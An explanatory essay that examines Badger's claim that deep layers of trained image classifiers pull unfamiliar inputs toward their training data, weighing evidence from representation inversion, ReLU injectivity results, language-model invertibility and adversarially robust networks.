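# Do trained image classifiers pull unfamiliar inputs toward their training data? What deep layers do, and what follows for reading features off a model

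## What would it mean for a classifier to pull an unfamiliar input toward its training data?

An image classifier is a neural network trained on many labelled pictures to sort images into a fixed list of classes, such as "dalmatian" or "sports car". It processes each picture through a series of layers. Researchers studying what a classifier responds to tend to look at the deep (later) layers, where activity corresponds more to whole objects than to edges or patches of colour. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, claimed that these layers turn any picture, however strange, into something that matches the training data.

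If Badger is right, a feature found in a deep layer may describe the training set rather than the input picture. Suppose a network trained on animal photographs receives a picture of a circuit board, and a deep unit that normally responds to fur becomes active. On Badger's account, the circuit board could have triggered activity that reflects the animal photographs, though the usual reading is that the circuit board itself has something fur-like about it, perhaps a texture. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that would fit Badger's account in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They attached verbal labels to features inside two classifiers and found that the labels of the active features suited familiar kinds of picture better than unfamiliar ones. A pull toward the training data is only one of several possible causes of that mismatch.

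### Representations and unfamiliar inputs

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, 268,203 of them for a 299 × 299 pixel colour image. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants called biases, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is that input's *representation* at that layer.

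Badger worked mainly with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with five successive stages called Conv1 to Conv5. Conv4 represents a picture with more than 369,000 numbers, which is more than the picture itself contains. Averaging Conv5's output over positions in the picture leaves 2,048 numbers. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) treats this vector as the network's representation of an image. The vector comes from the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the linear map that produces the class scores. A network trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of labelled photographs, produces 1,000 scores, one per class.

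Ordinary training adjusts the weights and constants until the scores agree with the labels. It does not directly constrain how the classifier handles pictures unlike those it was trained on, so whatever the deep layers do to an unfamiliar picture is a by-product of fitting the training pictures.

An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data; otherwise it is *out-of-distribution* (OOD), or unfamiliar. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfamiliarity. In covariate shift, the pictures change but the relation between picture and label stays the same, as when someone blurs the photographs. In semantic shift, that relation changes, typically because new classes appear. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of a dog shown to a model trained only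 on cats and mice.

Inputs can also be unfamiliar to different degrees. Ponde and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. They pointed out that similar visual features may well have appeared in the training data, though not as a separate class. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, measured the degree of unfamiliarity by training a small model to distinguish the training data from the new data. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell them apart, and 1 means it always could.

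### The manifold in the claim

Badger writes that "arbitrary inputs are mapped to manifolds learned during training". The background is the *manifold hypothesis*, for which Badger cites Cayton's *Algorithms for manifold learning* (2005). A d-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space close up around any of its points. For example, a curve through a three-dimensional room is a one-dimensional manifold. It has no volume, and a single number fixes a position along it. Cayton's example from images is a video of a person turning their head. Each frame has as many dimensions as it has pixels, but the frames vary in only a couple of ways, such as the angle of the head. The hypothesis is that natural data behave like this, lying on or near a thin curved set (the *data manifold*) inside the space of possible inputs, which for images consists mostly of visual static.

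Cayton wrote in 2005 that the extent of such structure in real data was still being explored, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, still describe the hypothesis as debated. They also cite evidence that pictures of different classes lie on separate, disconnected manifolds, which may be why Badger wrote "manifold or manifolds" elsewhere in the report. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that people in machine learning use "manifold" without mathematical rigour.

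Badger's claim goes well beyond the hypothesis, as the report acknowledges. The hypothesis is about where natural data lie, and it doesn't cover what a network does with a picture that lies somewhere else. Schulte and Rügamer proved that the layers of almost any standard network cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them, so if the training pictures occupy a low-dimensional set, their representations do too. This makes the target of the supposed mapping small, but it gives no reason to expect the network to map a picture of a circuit board onto that target.

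At any given layer, the training data produce a definite set of vectors, the *training representations*. The claim is that an unfamiliar input's representation ends up among them, which can be true or false whether or not the set is a manifold in the mathematical sense. Badger examined this only in convolutional classifiers and left open whether vision transformers behave the same way.

### Four fates for a strange input

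Suppose a layer outputs just two numbers, so each picture is represented as a point in a plane. Training pictures of cats are at (1, 0) and training pictures of dogs are at (−1, 0). The horizontal coordinate separates the classes, and the vertical coordinate never varied in training. An unfamiliar picture is at (0.2, 3). Assume for simplicity that the later layers leave the cat and dog points where they are. What might those layers do to the unfamiliar picture's point?

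The layers might *filter*, discarding whatever does not matter for the classes and passing on the rest. They would drop the vertical coordinate and put the picture at (0.2, 0). This is the textbook account of deep layers, which Badger described as "simply selecting" for features and set out to amend. The filtered point lies on the line through the two training points, 0.8 away from the nearer one. The 0.2 still distinguishes this picture from other unfamiliar ones, such as a picture at (−0.5, 7), which would end up at (−0.5, 0).

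*Mapping onto the training representations* is the stronger effect that Badger claimed. The picture goes to (1, 0), a point that a training cat could have produced, so the distance is 0 and the 0.2 is gone as well. Someone who examines the layer can't tell the picture from one of an ordinary cat.

Kang and colleagues observed a different effect, *shrinkage*. In the networks they examined, the representations of unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the directions the later weights pick out, so the representations shrink with each layer until the network's constants determine the output. In the plane, the picture might land at about (0.02, 0), which is close to the origin and 0.98 from the nearest training point.

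Or the later layers might do very little, and the picture *stays far off*, at (0.2, 3), about 3.1 from the nearest cat. Some measurements lean this way. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the penultimate representations of unfamiliar images stay more spread out than those of training images. (They measured how far the unfamiliar points lie from one another. How far they lie from the training points is a different quantity, so this is suggestive at best.)

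The network's answers are mostly not enough to tell these cases apart. Suppose the final linear map ignores the vertical coordinate and multiplies the horizontal one by 5 to get the score for "cat" over "dog", which the logistic formula converts into a probability.

| Outcome | Lands at | Distance to nearest training representation | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | (0.2, 0) | 0.8 | 73% |
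| Mapping onto the training representations | (1, 0) | 0 | 99% |
| Shrinkage | (0.02, 0) | 0.98 | 52% |
| Staying far off | (0.2, 3) | 3.1 | 73% |

All four outputs give "cat" the highest probability. Filtering and staying far off give identical probabilities, although one point is nearly four times as far from the training data as the other. Finding out which of these happened requires looking at the representations.

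Filtering can sometimes produce the same result as mapping. A badly blurred photograph of a cat might arrive at (1, 3), with a normal value in the coordinate that matters for its class and an abnormal one in the other. Filtering sends it to (1, 0), the same point as the training cats. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes this process, in which a classifier discards so much of its input that unfamiliar pictures become indistinguishable from familiar ones. Karmacharya and colleagues may have observed it in a vision transformer, where corrupted ImageNet photographs form separate clusters in the middle layers but largely overlap with the clean ones in the last. Even many such overlaps are therefore compatible with filtering alone. Badger's claim, however, is about arbitrary inputs, including those whose class-relevant coordinates look like nothing in the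 training set.

### A version that measurement could refute

The pull can be measured at each layer with a relative distance, which is the distance from an unfamiliar input's representation to the nearest training representation, divided by the spread of the training representations at that layer. The spread could be, for instance, the typical distance from an ordinary test picture to its own nearest training representation. A relative distance near 1 then means that the unfamiliar input is about as close to the training data as an ordinary test picture is. If Badger's claim is right, the relative distance should fall with depth, and fall by more than it does in an *untrained control*, the same measurement repeated on a network with random weights.

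The division corrects for differences in scale between layers. A layer that multiplied everything by 0.1 would cut the unfamiliar input's distance from 3.1 to 0.31, but it would shrink all other distances by the same factor, so the input would be no closer to the cats in relative terms.

The control is there because depth alone draws representations together. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, studied fully connected ReLU networks before any training and showed that the angle between the representations of any two inputs goes to zero as layers accumulate. For very wide layers, an angle θ becomes θ′ after one more layer, where

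cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π.

In an untrained network, two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. Two similar inputs that start 10° apart are still about 9.5° apart after three layers. If the 10° stands for the spread among familiar pictures and the 90° for the distance to an unfamiliar one, the relative distance has dropped from 9 to about 5.6. Dividing by the spread does not remove the effect, because wide angles shrink proportionally more than narrow ones. Convolutional networks can behave differently (Jakub and Nica cite work in which the effect depended on the type of input), which is a reason to run the control on the same architecture and pictures instead of relying on the formula.

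A version of this problem has already appeared in interpretability research on language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that a popular score for how well a verbal description fits a feature was much the same for trained transformers and those with randomised weights. Comparing against one random network may not be enough either, since Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that even high-level findings about a model can depend on its random seed.

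A falling relative distance is still weak evidence for mapping, because filtering and shrinkage can also lower it. Suppose the cats and dogs in the plane have a spread of 0.1. The newcomer starts at a relative distance of 31, which filtering would reduce to 8 and shrinkage to 9.8. Either fall could easily be larger than that of an untrained control. Mapping differs in that it brings the relative distance down to about 1 or below. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) provides a way to check the endpoint. A representation that coincides with a familiar one must also be the same distance from every class centre. A training cat is 0 from the cat centre and 2 from the dog centre, while the filtered newcomer is 0.8 and 1.2 away, a combination no training picture has.

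The choice of distance measure can also produce a misleading answer. Cosine distance, one of several measures that Ponde and colleagues use, compares only the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The cosine distance between any two of (0.2, 0), (0.02, 0) and (1, 0) is zero, so filtering and shrinkage would both look like perfect mapping. The problem is worse with two classes on a line than it would be with a thousand classes, but ignoring length always hides shrinkage.

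Changes in the spread can mislead in the opposite direction. Late in training, each class's penultimate representations can gather tightly around their mean, as part of neural collapse. If the spread of the cats fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the filtered newcomer's relative distance would jump from 8 to 80 even though it had not moved. Also comparing its distance with the gap between the classes (0.8 against 2) helps avoid mistaking that jump for movement away from the cats.

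Badger did not measure distances to the training representations. The evidence in the 2022 report is mostly pictures recovered from individual layers, so its strength depends on the recovery method.

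## How can an image be recovered from a layer, and why do deep layers lose the original?

Badger recovered images from a layer by *representation inversion*, which takes the vector that the layer produces for a target picture and searches for an image that makes the layer produce nearly the same vector. If the search returns a near copy of the target, the vector contained enough information to rebuild it. If it returns something else, either the layer discarded information or the search failed, and Badger spends a good part of the report trying to work out which.

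Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) brought the technique to convolutional networks in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. The idea of finding an input to match a given network output is older, and they credit a 1986 paper by Williams. They minimised the squared distance between the two representations plus two penalties that favour natural-looking images, one on extreme pixel values and one on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They recovered five images from the same 1,000 output numbers of an ImageNet network. The images look different from one another, but the network's outputs for them are practically the same.

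### The search, step by step

Badger's version works as follows.

1. Run the target picture *a* through the network up to the chosen layer and store its representation, O(*a*).
2. Make a start image by drawing every pixel value at random from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 1/20, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. This gives light grey static.
3. Run the current image through the same layers and add up the absolute differences between its representation and O(*a*). This sum is the L1 distance.
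4. Compute the gradient *g* of that distance with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which changing the pixels would increase the distance fastest. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Move the pixels a small step the other way: *a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*ₙ − ε*g*.
6. Optionally, blur the result slightly with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, whose width falls from 2.4 pixels to 0.4 over the run.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of iterations.

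The step size ε fell from about 1/2 for Conv1 to 1/1000 for Conv5. Badger chose these values by random search, keeping those that gave the closest match. The blur steers the search towards smooth images, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi's penalties do. Badger's main observations on untrained networks also held without the blur.

Badger checked whether a search succeeded by adding faint random noise (standard deviation 1/20) to the target and measuring how far this moved the target's representation. The search passes if the recovered image's representation is closer to the target's than the noisy copy's is. The check uses Euclidean distance so that it does not reuse the quantity the search minimised.

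Passing this check shows that the search made real progress, but the remaining error in the representation could still correspond to a large error in the picture. Random noise changes a picture a little in every direction, including the directions that the layer amplifies most, so a tiny change in pixels can move the representation a long way. A recovered image can therefore beat the noised copy by being right in the amplified directions, even if it is badly wrong in the others. *Input Representations and Depth*, Badger's longer web version of the report, acknowledges that the noised copy is unusually close to the original for an image whose representation is that far off.

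### What untrained networks lose

Badger ran the search on ResNets with random weights, where any loss must come from the architecture. Recovery of the target, a photograph of a dalmatian, got worse with depth, and by Conv4 the dog's spots had disappeared. The recovered images that Badger checked still passed, in ResNet-50 and in 18-layer and 152-layer ResNets. The Conv5 image from the 152-layer network was worse than the one from ResNet-50, so depth seemed to matter separately from layer size.

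Badger then tracked two errors during a search. The representation error is the distance between the representations of the recovered image and the dalmatian, and the pixel error is the distance between their pixels. At Conv2 the representation error decayed roughly exponentially while the pixel error grew. At Conv5 the two errors moved in opposite directions throughout, so the image itself matched the dalmatian less closely as its representation matched more closely. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic made no difference. Badger concluded that these layers are *non-unique*, meaning many images (preimages) give approximately the same representation, and found signs that Conv5 remains non-unique after training.

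This is not true of all untrained networks, however. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) reports inverting an untrained VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and recovering images it describes as photographically accurate from all 16 convolutional layers and all five pooling layers. The trained version did worse, and its fifth pooling layer rarely gave back even the contours of the picture. *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) reports that untrained networks also did better than trained ones when the inversion was done by a decoder, a network trained to do it in one pass.

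Several differences might explain why He and colleagues succeeded where Badger didn't. They used average pooling instead of max pooling, and a stronger optimiser (L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the error). For their main network, they drew several sets of random weights per layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. Purely random weights also beat the trained network, though. Nobody seems to have varied these differences one at a time, so it's hard to say how much of the loss in Badger's ResNets comes from depth itself.

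Their result also shows that a recovered image can look right even when the representation doesn't determine it uniquely. For a 256 × 256 colour image, the fifth pooling layer of VGG-19 gives 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the image. These are too few to determine every pixel value, but the monkey was still recognisable in the recovered image.

### When the information is gone

Some operations inside a network, such as averaging, have no inverse. A layer that averages two neighbouring pixels outputs 2.5 whether their values are 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or 0 and 5. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, ReLU turns every negative value into zero, and a linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs always gives the same output for many different inputs.

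ResNet-50's first convolution turns the 268,203 numbers of the image into more than a million, and *Input Representations and Depth* reports near-perfect recovery of the image from its output, with or without training. Recovery is visibly worse after the normalisation and max pooling that follow, especially in the untrained network.

Badger tested the idea more cleanly on small, untrained, fully connected networks without ReLU. The input was the dalmatian image reduced to 29 × 29 pixels (2,523 numbers), and Badger varied the width of the first hidden layer.

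- With 1,000 or 2,000 units, the representation error kept falling but the pixel error did not. For the 2,000-unit network it was no lower after 100,000 steps than after 1,000.
- With 3,000 units, the pixel error fell as well, to about 0.1 after 200,000 steps.

Linear algebra predicts this, because a linear map from 2,523 numbers to 2,000 leaves at least 523 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the output. With 1,000 units, there are at least 1,523. The search gets no gradient along those directions, so the start image's components along them stay the same however long the search runs.

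### When the information is there but hard to reach

A map can have an exact inverse and still be nearly useless to invert. Suppose a map on two numbers shrinks the first 1,000-fold and leaves the second alone, and the target is the origin, which maps to itself. The point (1, 1) is about 1.4 units from the target, and its output, (0.001, 1), is at an L1 distance of 1.001 from the target's output. The point (1000, 0) is 1,000 units from the target, but its output, (1, 0), is at an L1 distance of 1, so the faraway point is the better match when judged by outputs.

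Mathematicians call such a map *poorly conditioned*. The two points have different outputs, and a search would eventually find the true target, but it can take a very long time. If the search minimises half the squared distance with a step size that corrects the second axis in one step, each step removes only a millionth of the remaining error along the first axis. Halving that error takes about 693,000 steps.

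Stacking layers tends to make this worse because the shrinking and stretching can compound. In Badger's linear networks with enough units in every layer, adding layers worsened the image recovered in a fixed number of steps, but raising the number of steps from 500 to 10,000 made up for it. Extra steps did not help in the narrow networks.

Badger also inverted such a network exactly, by multiplying the output by the inverse of each weight matrix in turn. This worked in 64-bit arithmetic but not in 32-bit. The web version then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/1000 to the output before inverting. The median result was more than 40,000 units from the original, while a noised copy of the picture was less than 3 units away. Nearly all of these results had pixel values far outside the range from 0 to 1, so they weren't images. A gradient search starting from grey static stays in a more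 sensible region, and one short run of 220 steps ended 2.84 units from the original. Recovered images therefore look reasonable partly because of where the search starts.

Badger thinks both exact non-uniqueness and poor conditioning are at work in the ResNets. Badger takes the rising pixel error as the sign of exact non-uniqueness, because poor conditioning should slow a search down without sending it in the wrong direction. I don't think the error curve is strong enough evidence for that conclusion.

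If different images gave exactly the same output in a linear layer, that would not raise the pixel error either. Small enough gradient steps never move the image further from the original there, and the error falls until only the part that the output doesn't determine is left. The error can rise only if ReLU and max pooling make the network nonlinear or the steps are large enough to overshoot. It also rose slightly in the narrow linear networks, which have neither ReLU nor max pooling, so overshooting probably plays some part.

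Conv5 has roughly 200,000 outputs, fewer than the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 image with three colour channels. The web version counts only 89,401 input values because it leaves out the colour channels. No continuous map into a space with fewer dimensions can give every input its own output, so some different images must share the same Conv5 output. Conv4 has 369,000 outputs, more than the image has values. But outputs that ReLU has set to zero stay at zero under small changes to the picture, so only the positive ones help distinguish it from similar pictures. If fewer than about 73% of Conv4's outputs are positive for a given picture, that picture can change slightly in some directions without affecting the representation.

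### How much extra width does ReLU require?

Badger turned this last point into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that ReLU sets a unit to zero. Badger concludes that each layer must be 1/*p* times as wide as the one before, so an input of *m* numbers needs *m*(1/*p*)ⁿ units at layer *n*.

If *p* is the chance that ReLU sets a unit to zero, the factor should be 1/(1 − *p*), because only the remaining units still carry information. The two expressions agree only at *p* = 1/2, the case Badger goes on to discuss, where both double the width. At *p* = 0.9 only a tenth of the units survive, so the layer needs to be ten times as wide, while 1/*p* gives a factor of 1.1. The error comes from the definition of *p*. *Input Representations and Depth* defines it as the chance that a unit stays positive, which makes 1/*p* correct.

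The corrected count is about right for recovering one given picture from one layer. Each positive unit gives one linear equation about the input, and these equations determine the input when there are as many independent ones as unknowns. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that a random layer 2.1 times as wide as its input is enough to determine a given input.

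A layer needs more units to guarantee that *every* input has its own representation, a property called *injectivity*. Puthawala and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer must be at least twice as wide as its input, even with ideal weights. In a layer without biases, this is because a unit that is positive for an input *x* is zero for −*x*, so the two inputs need separate sets of units. Random weights require a wider layer. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proved that injectivity has a sharp threshold below 7 times the input width, and numerical estimates put it near 6.7. At that width, a typical input activates about 3.35 units for each number in the input, but the worst input activates only one for each.

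The exponent in Badger's formula is a bigger problem than the factor, because it assumes that every layer must widen the network by the full factor again. Stojnic (2024), in *Deep ReLU networks*, calculated upper bounds on the width that random networks need to give every input its own representation. According to these bounds, little extra widening is needed after the first layer.

| Depth of the layer | Width if every layer doubles | Stojnic's upper bound |
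|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × input | 6.70 × input |
| 2 | 4 × input | 8.27 × input |
| 3 | 8 × input | 9.49 × input |
| 4 | 16 × input | 10.12 × input |

By the fourth layer, repeated doubling requires more width than Stojnic's bound, even though the bound covers every possible input. Stojnic's bound can be lower because a later layer only has to separate the vectors that the earlier layers can produce. If the first layer turns 1,000 numbers into 6,700, its outputs still vary in only 1,000 independent ways. Puthawala and colleagues give an extreme example, a second ReLU layer that copies its input. The first layer's outputs are never negative, so the copy loses nothing, although the second layer would fail the test on its own. They also proved that doubling the width once across the whole network can be enough.

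Badger's estimate of how preimages multiply has the same weakness. Badger reasons that if each layer had 100 possible inputs for a given output, *n* layers would have 100ⁿ. But many of those combinations may require vectors that no image produces. Depth can still lose information, as in a ResNet whose later stages shrink, but the loss doesn't have to grow exponentially.

### Why language models can be different

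A result about language models seems at first to conflict with this. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely have different representations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The result holds for random starting weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

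The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' representations as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Constructing weights that separate the two prompts rules out the first possibility. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one, and since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, they separate all pairs at once. A training step preserves this because it can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

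Nikolaou and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models. As the theorem predicts, they found no two prompts with the same representation. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers text from its representations one token at a time. The representation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so SIPIT can try candidate tokens until one reproduces that representation. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

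None of this contradicts the results on images, because the theorem is about a finite set of prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), which extends the theorem to individual layers, calls that finiteness crucial. Badger's linear layer with 2,000 units shows why. Random weights will give any two images chosen in advance different representations with probability one, just as in the theorem. But each image belongs to a 523-dimensional set of images with exactly the same representation, and a search that adjusts pixels continuously can end up anywhere in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer's components are not injective on continuous vectors, and they leave vision transformers as an open problem.

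(Stored photographs are strictly speaking a finite set too, with 256 levels for each colour value. This doesn't rescue the search, which is not restricted to those levels. The theorem also says only that two representations differ, and the difference could be far too small to use.)

ReLU is another obstacle because it is not real-analytic. A unit gives the same output for any two images that push it below zero. This happens for a large share of possible weights, but the proof holds only if it happens for almost none. For this reason, von Strauss excludes ReLU networks from the formal argument. Rounding can also make representations coincide. Rounding the activations of language models to 4 bits produced a small number of matches, while rounding to 8 bits produced none.

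Even for text, gradient descent may not find the unique answer. *Information between tokens*, another of Badger's web pages, describes a search that used only the last position's activations in the first block of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model. For the prompt "Mario the man versus Mario the idea", the search recovered only the final word. Badger inferred that too little information passes between tokens to identify the others. If the theorem applies, those activations did contain enough information in exact arithmetic, and the search failed to extract it.

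Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, measured this kind of failure on GPT-2. They replaced each unknown token with a continuous vector, adjusted the vector by gradient descent, and then ran the nearest real tokens through the model to find the one that reproduced the target hidden state. With 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps raised this to about 84%, and increasing the candidate limit to 10,000 as well raised it to 97.5%. They attribute the remaining errors to flat regions, where the vector settles away from the correct token even though its representation matches well. A text search can escape such a region by checking real tokens one by one, but a search over pixels has no comparable list to check, so it returns whichever image it has reached.

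## What is the evidence that trained deep layers impose the training data on any input?

The evidence is a small set of pictures that Badger recovered from three versions of ResNet-50. One had random weights, one was trained on ImageNet, and one was trained on pure noise. The targets were photographs of a dalmatian and a Tesla coil.

### A dalmatian with the wrong spots

The dalmatian photograph shows one of ImageNet's classes and has detail at several scales, from the dog's outline to the exact arrangement of its spots. The images Badger recovered from the first three stages of the ImageNet-trained network had the spots in the right places, and the earliest were nearly perfect copies. Those from Conv4 and Conv5 showed a cartoon-like dog with a still recognisable head and nostrils but a noticeably different pattern of spots. In *Input Representations and Depth*, Badger adds that the later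 layers exaggerate the snout.

In the untrained network, the original spots vanish at Conv4, which is also where the new spots appear in the trained network. Badger infers from these two results that the architecture loses the original spots and training supplies a replacement based on what the network learned. The results were the same without the blurring step.

Filtering would explain the picture just as well. To recognise a dalmatian, a layer has to represent dark spots on white fur, but it can discard the position of each spot. A search for an input that matches this representation has to put spots somewhere, and almost any arrangement will do. *Input Representations and Depth* similarly notes that identifying the dog doesn't require the precise pattern. The target was also a familiar kind of picture, so its representation should be near the training representations whatever the deep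 layers do to unfamiliar inputs.

In *Input Generation III*, an earlier page, Badger inverted ResNet's class scores, the network's final output, for two photographs of dalmatians. One photograph included the dog's body and legs, and the recovered image emphasised them. The other showed only the face, and so did the image recovered from it. The scores therefore contained information about more than the breed. This rules out a crude version of the claim, in which the network replaces every dalmatian with the same standard one, but not Badger's version, because ImageNet contains dalmatians in many poses.

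### An object outside the training classes

ImageNet has no class for the Tesla coil, a device that throws off long electric sparks. Badger found that images recovered from the ImageNet-trained network were much clearer than those from the untrained one. *Input Representations and Depth* specifies that this happened in the early and middle layers.

After training on ImageNet, many filters in the first layer are wavelets, small striped patterns that respond to edges. Badger suggests that these filters make the outputs for different images more distinct, so fewer images fit any given output. The search then returns a sharper picture because the blurred candidates no longer fit. The effect may depend on the network or the search, since He and colleagues found the opposite in VGG-19.

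On its own, this result counts slightly against the idea that training imposes familiar content. Training on ImageNet made the network's representation of an unfamiliar object more faithful, at least in the layers where Badger describes a change. This sharpening doesn't contradict Badger's claim, which is about the deep layers. But if that claim is right, the coil should look more like an ImageNet picture at Conv4 or Conv5, much as the dalmatian gained new spots. Badger doesn't report such a change. If the coil had turned into a fountain or a table lamp, that would have been much better evidence than the dalmatian.

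A photograph of a Tesla coil is also only mildly unfamiliar to this network, because it has edges, shadows and smooth surfaces like those in millions of other photographs. The same photograph would be unfamiliar in almost every respect to a network never trained on photographs.

### A network trained on noise

Badger created such a network by training ResNet-50 on 10,000 images of random noise, each randomly assigned one of 100 labels. The pixel values came from a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/3 (*Input Representations and Depth* gives 1/4). Because the labels were random, the network could learn them only by memorising the individual images, which it did.

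Badger then gave the network the photograph of the Tesla coil and inverted its layers. The images from the early layers were no clearer than those from the untrained network, and the first layer had not developed wavelets. The images from Conv3 and Conv4 were noticeably less clear than those from either the untrained or the ImageNet-trained network. Badger describes the images from the middle and deep layers as nearly indistinguishable from the training noise. *Input Representations and Depth* concludes that Conv3 to Conv5 contain almost no information about the coil and "infer that it must resemble the random training data".

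The pictures in the main part of Badger's report come from searches with blurring, which failed Badger's success check, a comparison with a slightly noised copy of the target. Badger attributes this to the training data, since noise is nothing like a smoothed version of itself. The searches without blurring passed, and the images they recovered, shown in the appendix, looked much the same. The appendix images are therefore the ones to use as evidence.

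Even their passing the check is hard to interpret. This network had learned to tell thousands of noise patterns apart, so it is probably very sensitive to faint noise, and adding some to the coil could change the representation a lot. That would make the check easier to pass than it was in the ImageNet-trained network. Badger's caption also gives the added noise a mean of 0.7 instead of 0, which would brighten the whole copy and make the check even easier. The 0.7 is probably a mistake, because the caption describes this as the standard copy and 0.7 is the mean of the start image.

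### From the pictures to the claim

Badger draws the general claim from the noise experiment, and also sees support for a proposal that Geoffrey Hinton made in 2007, that recognising images and generating them require one another. The report doesn't set out the argument in steps, but it seems to need these:

1. The recovered image and the Tesla coil have nearly the same representation.
2. The recovered image looks like the training noise.
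3. An image that looks like the training noise has a representation among the training representations.
4. So the coil's representation is among the training representations too.
5. Training caused this, because it doesn't happen in the untrained network.
6. The same thing happens to arbitrary inputs in other trained classifiers.

The comparison with the untrained network is the best part of the argument. The architecture, target and search were the same, yet Conv3 and Conv4 gave a clearer coil before training than after, so training on noise evidently made the coil harder to recover. But the comparison measures how much of the coil survives in the representation, while the claim is about where the representation ends up. A layer could lose almost all information about the coil and still map it far from every training representation, or shrink it towards zero.

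Getting from one to the other requires the third step, which I think is the weakest. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, showed why an image's appearance is a poor guide to its representation. They took two photographs and adjusted the pixels of the first until its penultimate representation nearly matched that of the second. In ordinarily trained networks, the adjusted photograph tended to look almost identical to the one they had started from. If a photograph of a dog can have the representation of a photograph of a crab, an image of noise can have the representation of a Tesla coil, wherever that happens to be. (Badger's search also starts from static, so a static-like result might owe more to the start image than to the training set.)

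Appearance is an especially bad guide to the distance between noise images. Two independent noise images with a standard deviation of 1/3 look alike to a person, but at 299 × 299 pixels they are about 244 units apart. A plain mid-grey image is only about 173 units from either of them. So a new noise image can look like the training noise and still be further from every training image than a plain grey image is. Deep layers might still represent all noise images similarly, but a network that has memorised 10,000 particular noise images may not represent a new one in the same way. Badger doesn't report testing the network on new noise images.

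It's also unclear what "manifold" means in this experiment. The manifold hypothesis concerns natural images, whereas independent noise varies in as many ways as there are pixel values and has no low-dimensional structure for a network to learn. The training data still give 10,000 vectors per layer, and the coil could have landed among them. In that case, the result concerns memorised points and doesn't show that a network trained on photographs would pull a strange input onto a smooth surface of photograph-like representations.

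Badger judged the resemblance to noise by eye. A direct measurement would have been fairly easy. One could compute the distance from the coil's Conv5 representation in the noise-trained network to the nearest of the 10,000 training representations, then do the same for some fresh noise images and for the untrained network.

Extending the claim to any input goes beyond the experiments, which include only one unfamiliar object and one network trained on noise. Badger writes that the results appear to hold for other convolutional classifiers, such as GoogLeNet, but does not present the noise experiment for any of them. Badger also leaves open whether the results hold for transformers and other non-convolutional models.

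### Other inversions of unfamiliar images

The closest earlier test, in the same paper by Engstrom and colleagues, suggests the opposite, at least for one kind of network. They trained some ResNet-50s normally and others to be *adversarially robust*. In robust training, an attacker alters each training image within a small distance limit to increase the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns to classify the altered image. They then inverted the penultimate layer by gradient descent, with no penalty for unnatural-looking images.

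With robust networks, the recovered images resembled their targets, even when the targets were photographs from classes absent from the training data or structured random patterns. If the penultimate layer had mapped those patterns onto representations of training photographs, we would not expect the search to recover the patterns so consistently. With ordinary networks, the image recovered for a test photograph often looked more like the search's starting image than like the target.

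Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from its start image. With an ordinary network, the search could closely match the target's representation while staying near that image, but with a robust network it could do so only when the limit was much larger than the changes the network had been trained to resist. The recovered picture is therefore much better evidence about the representation when it comes from a robust network than when it comes from an ordinary one like Badger's.

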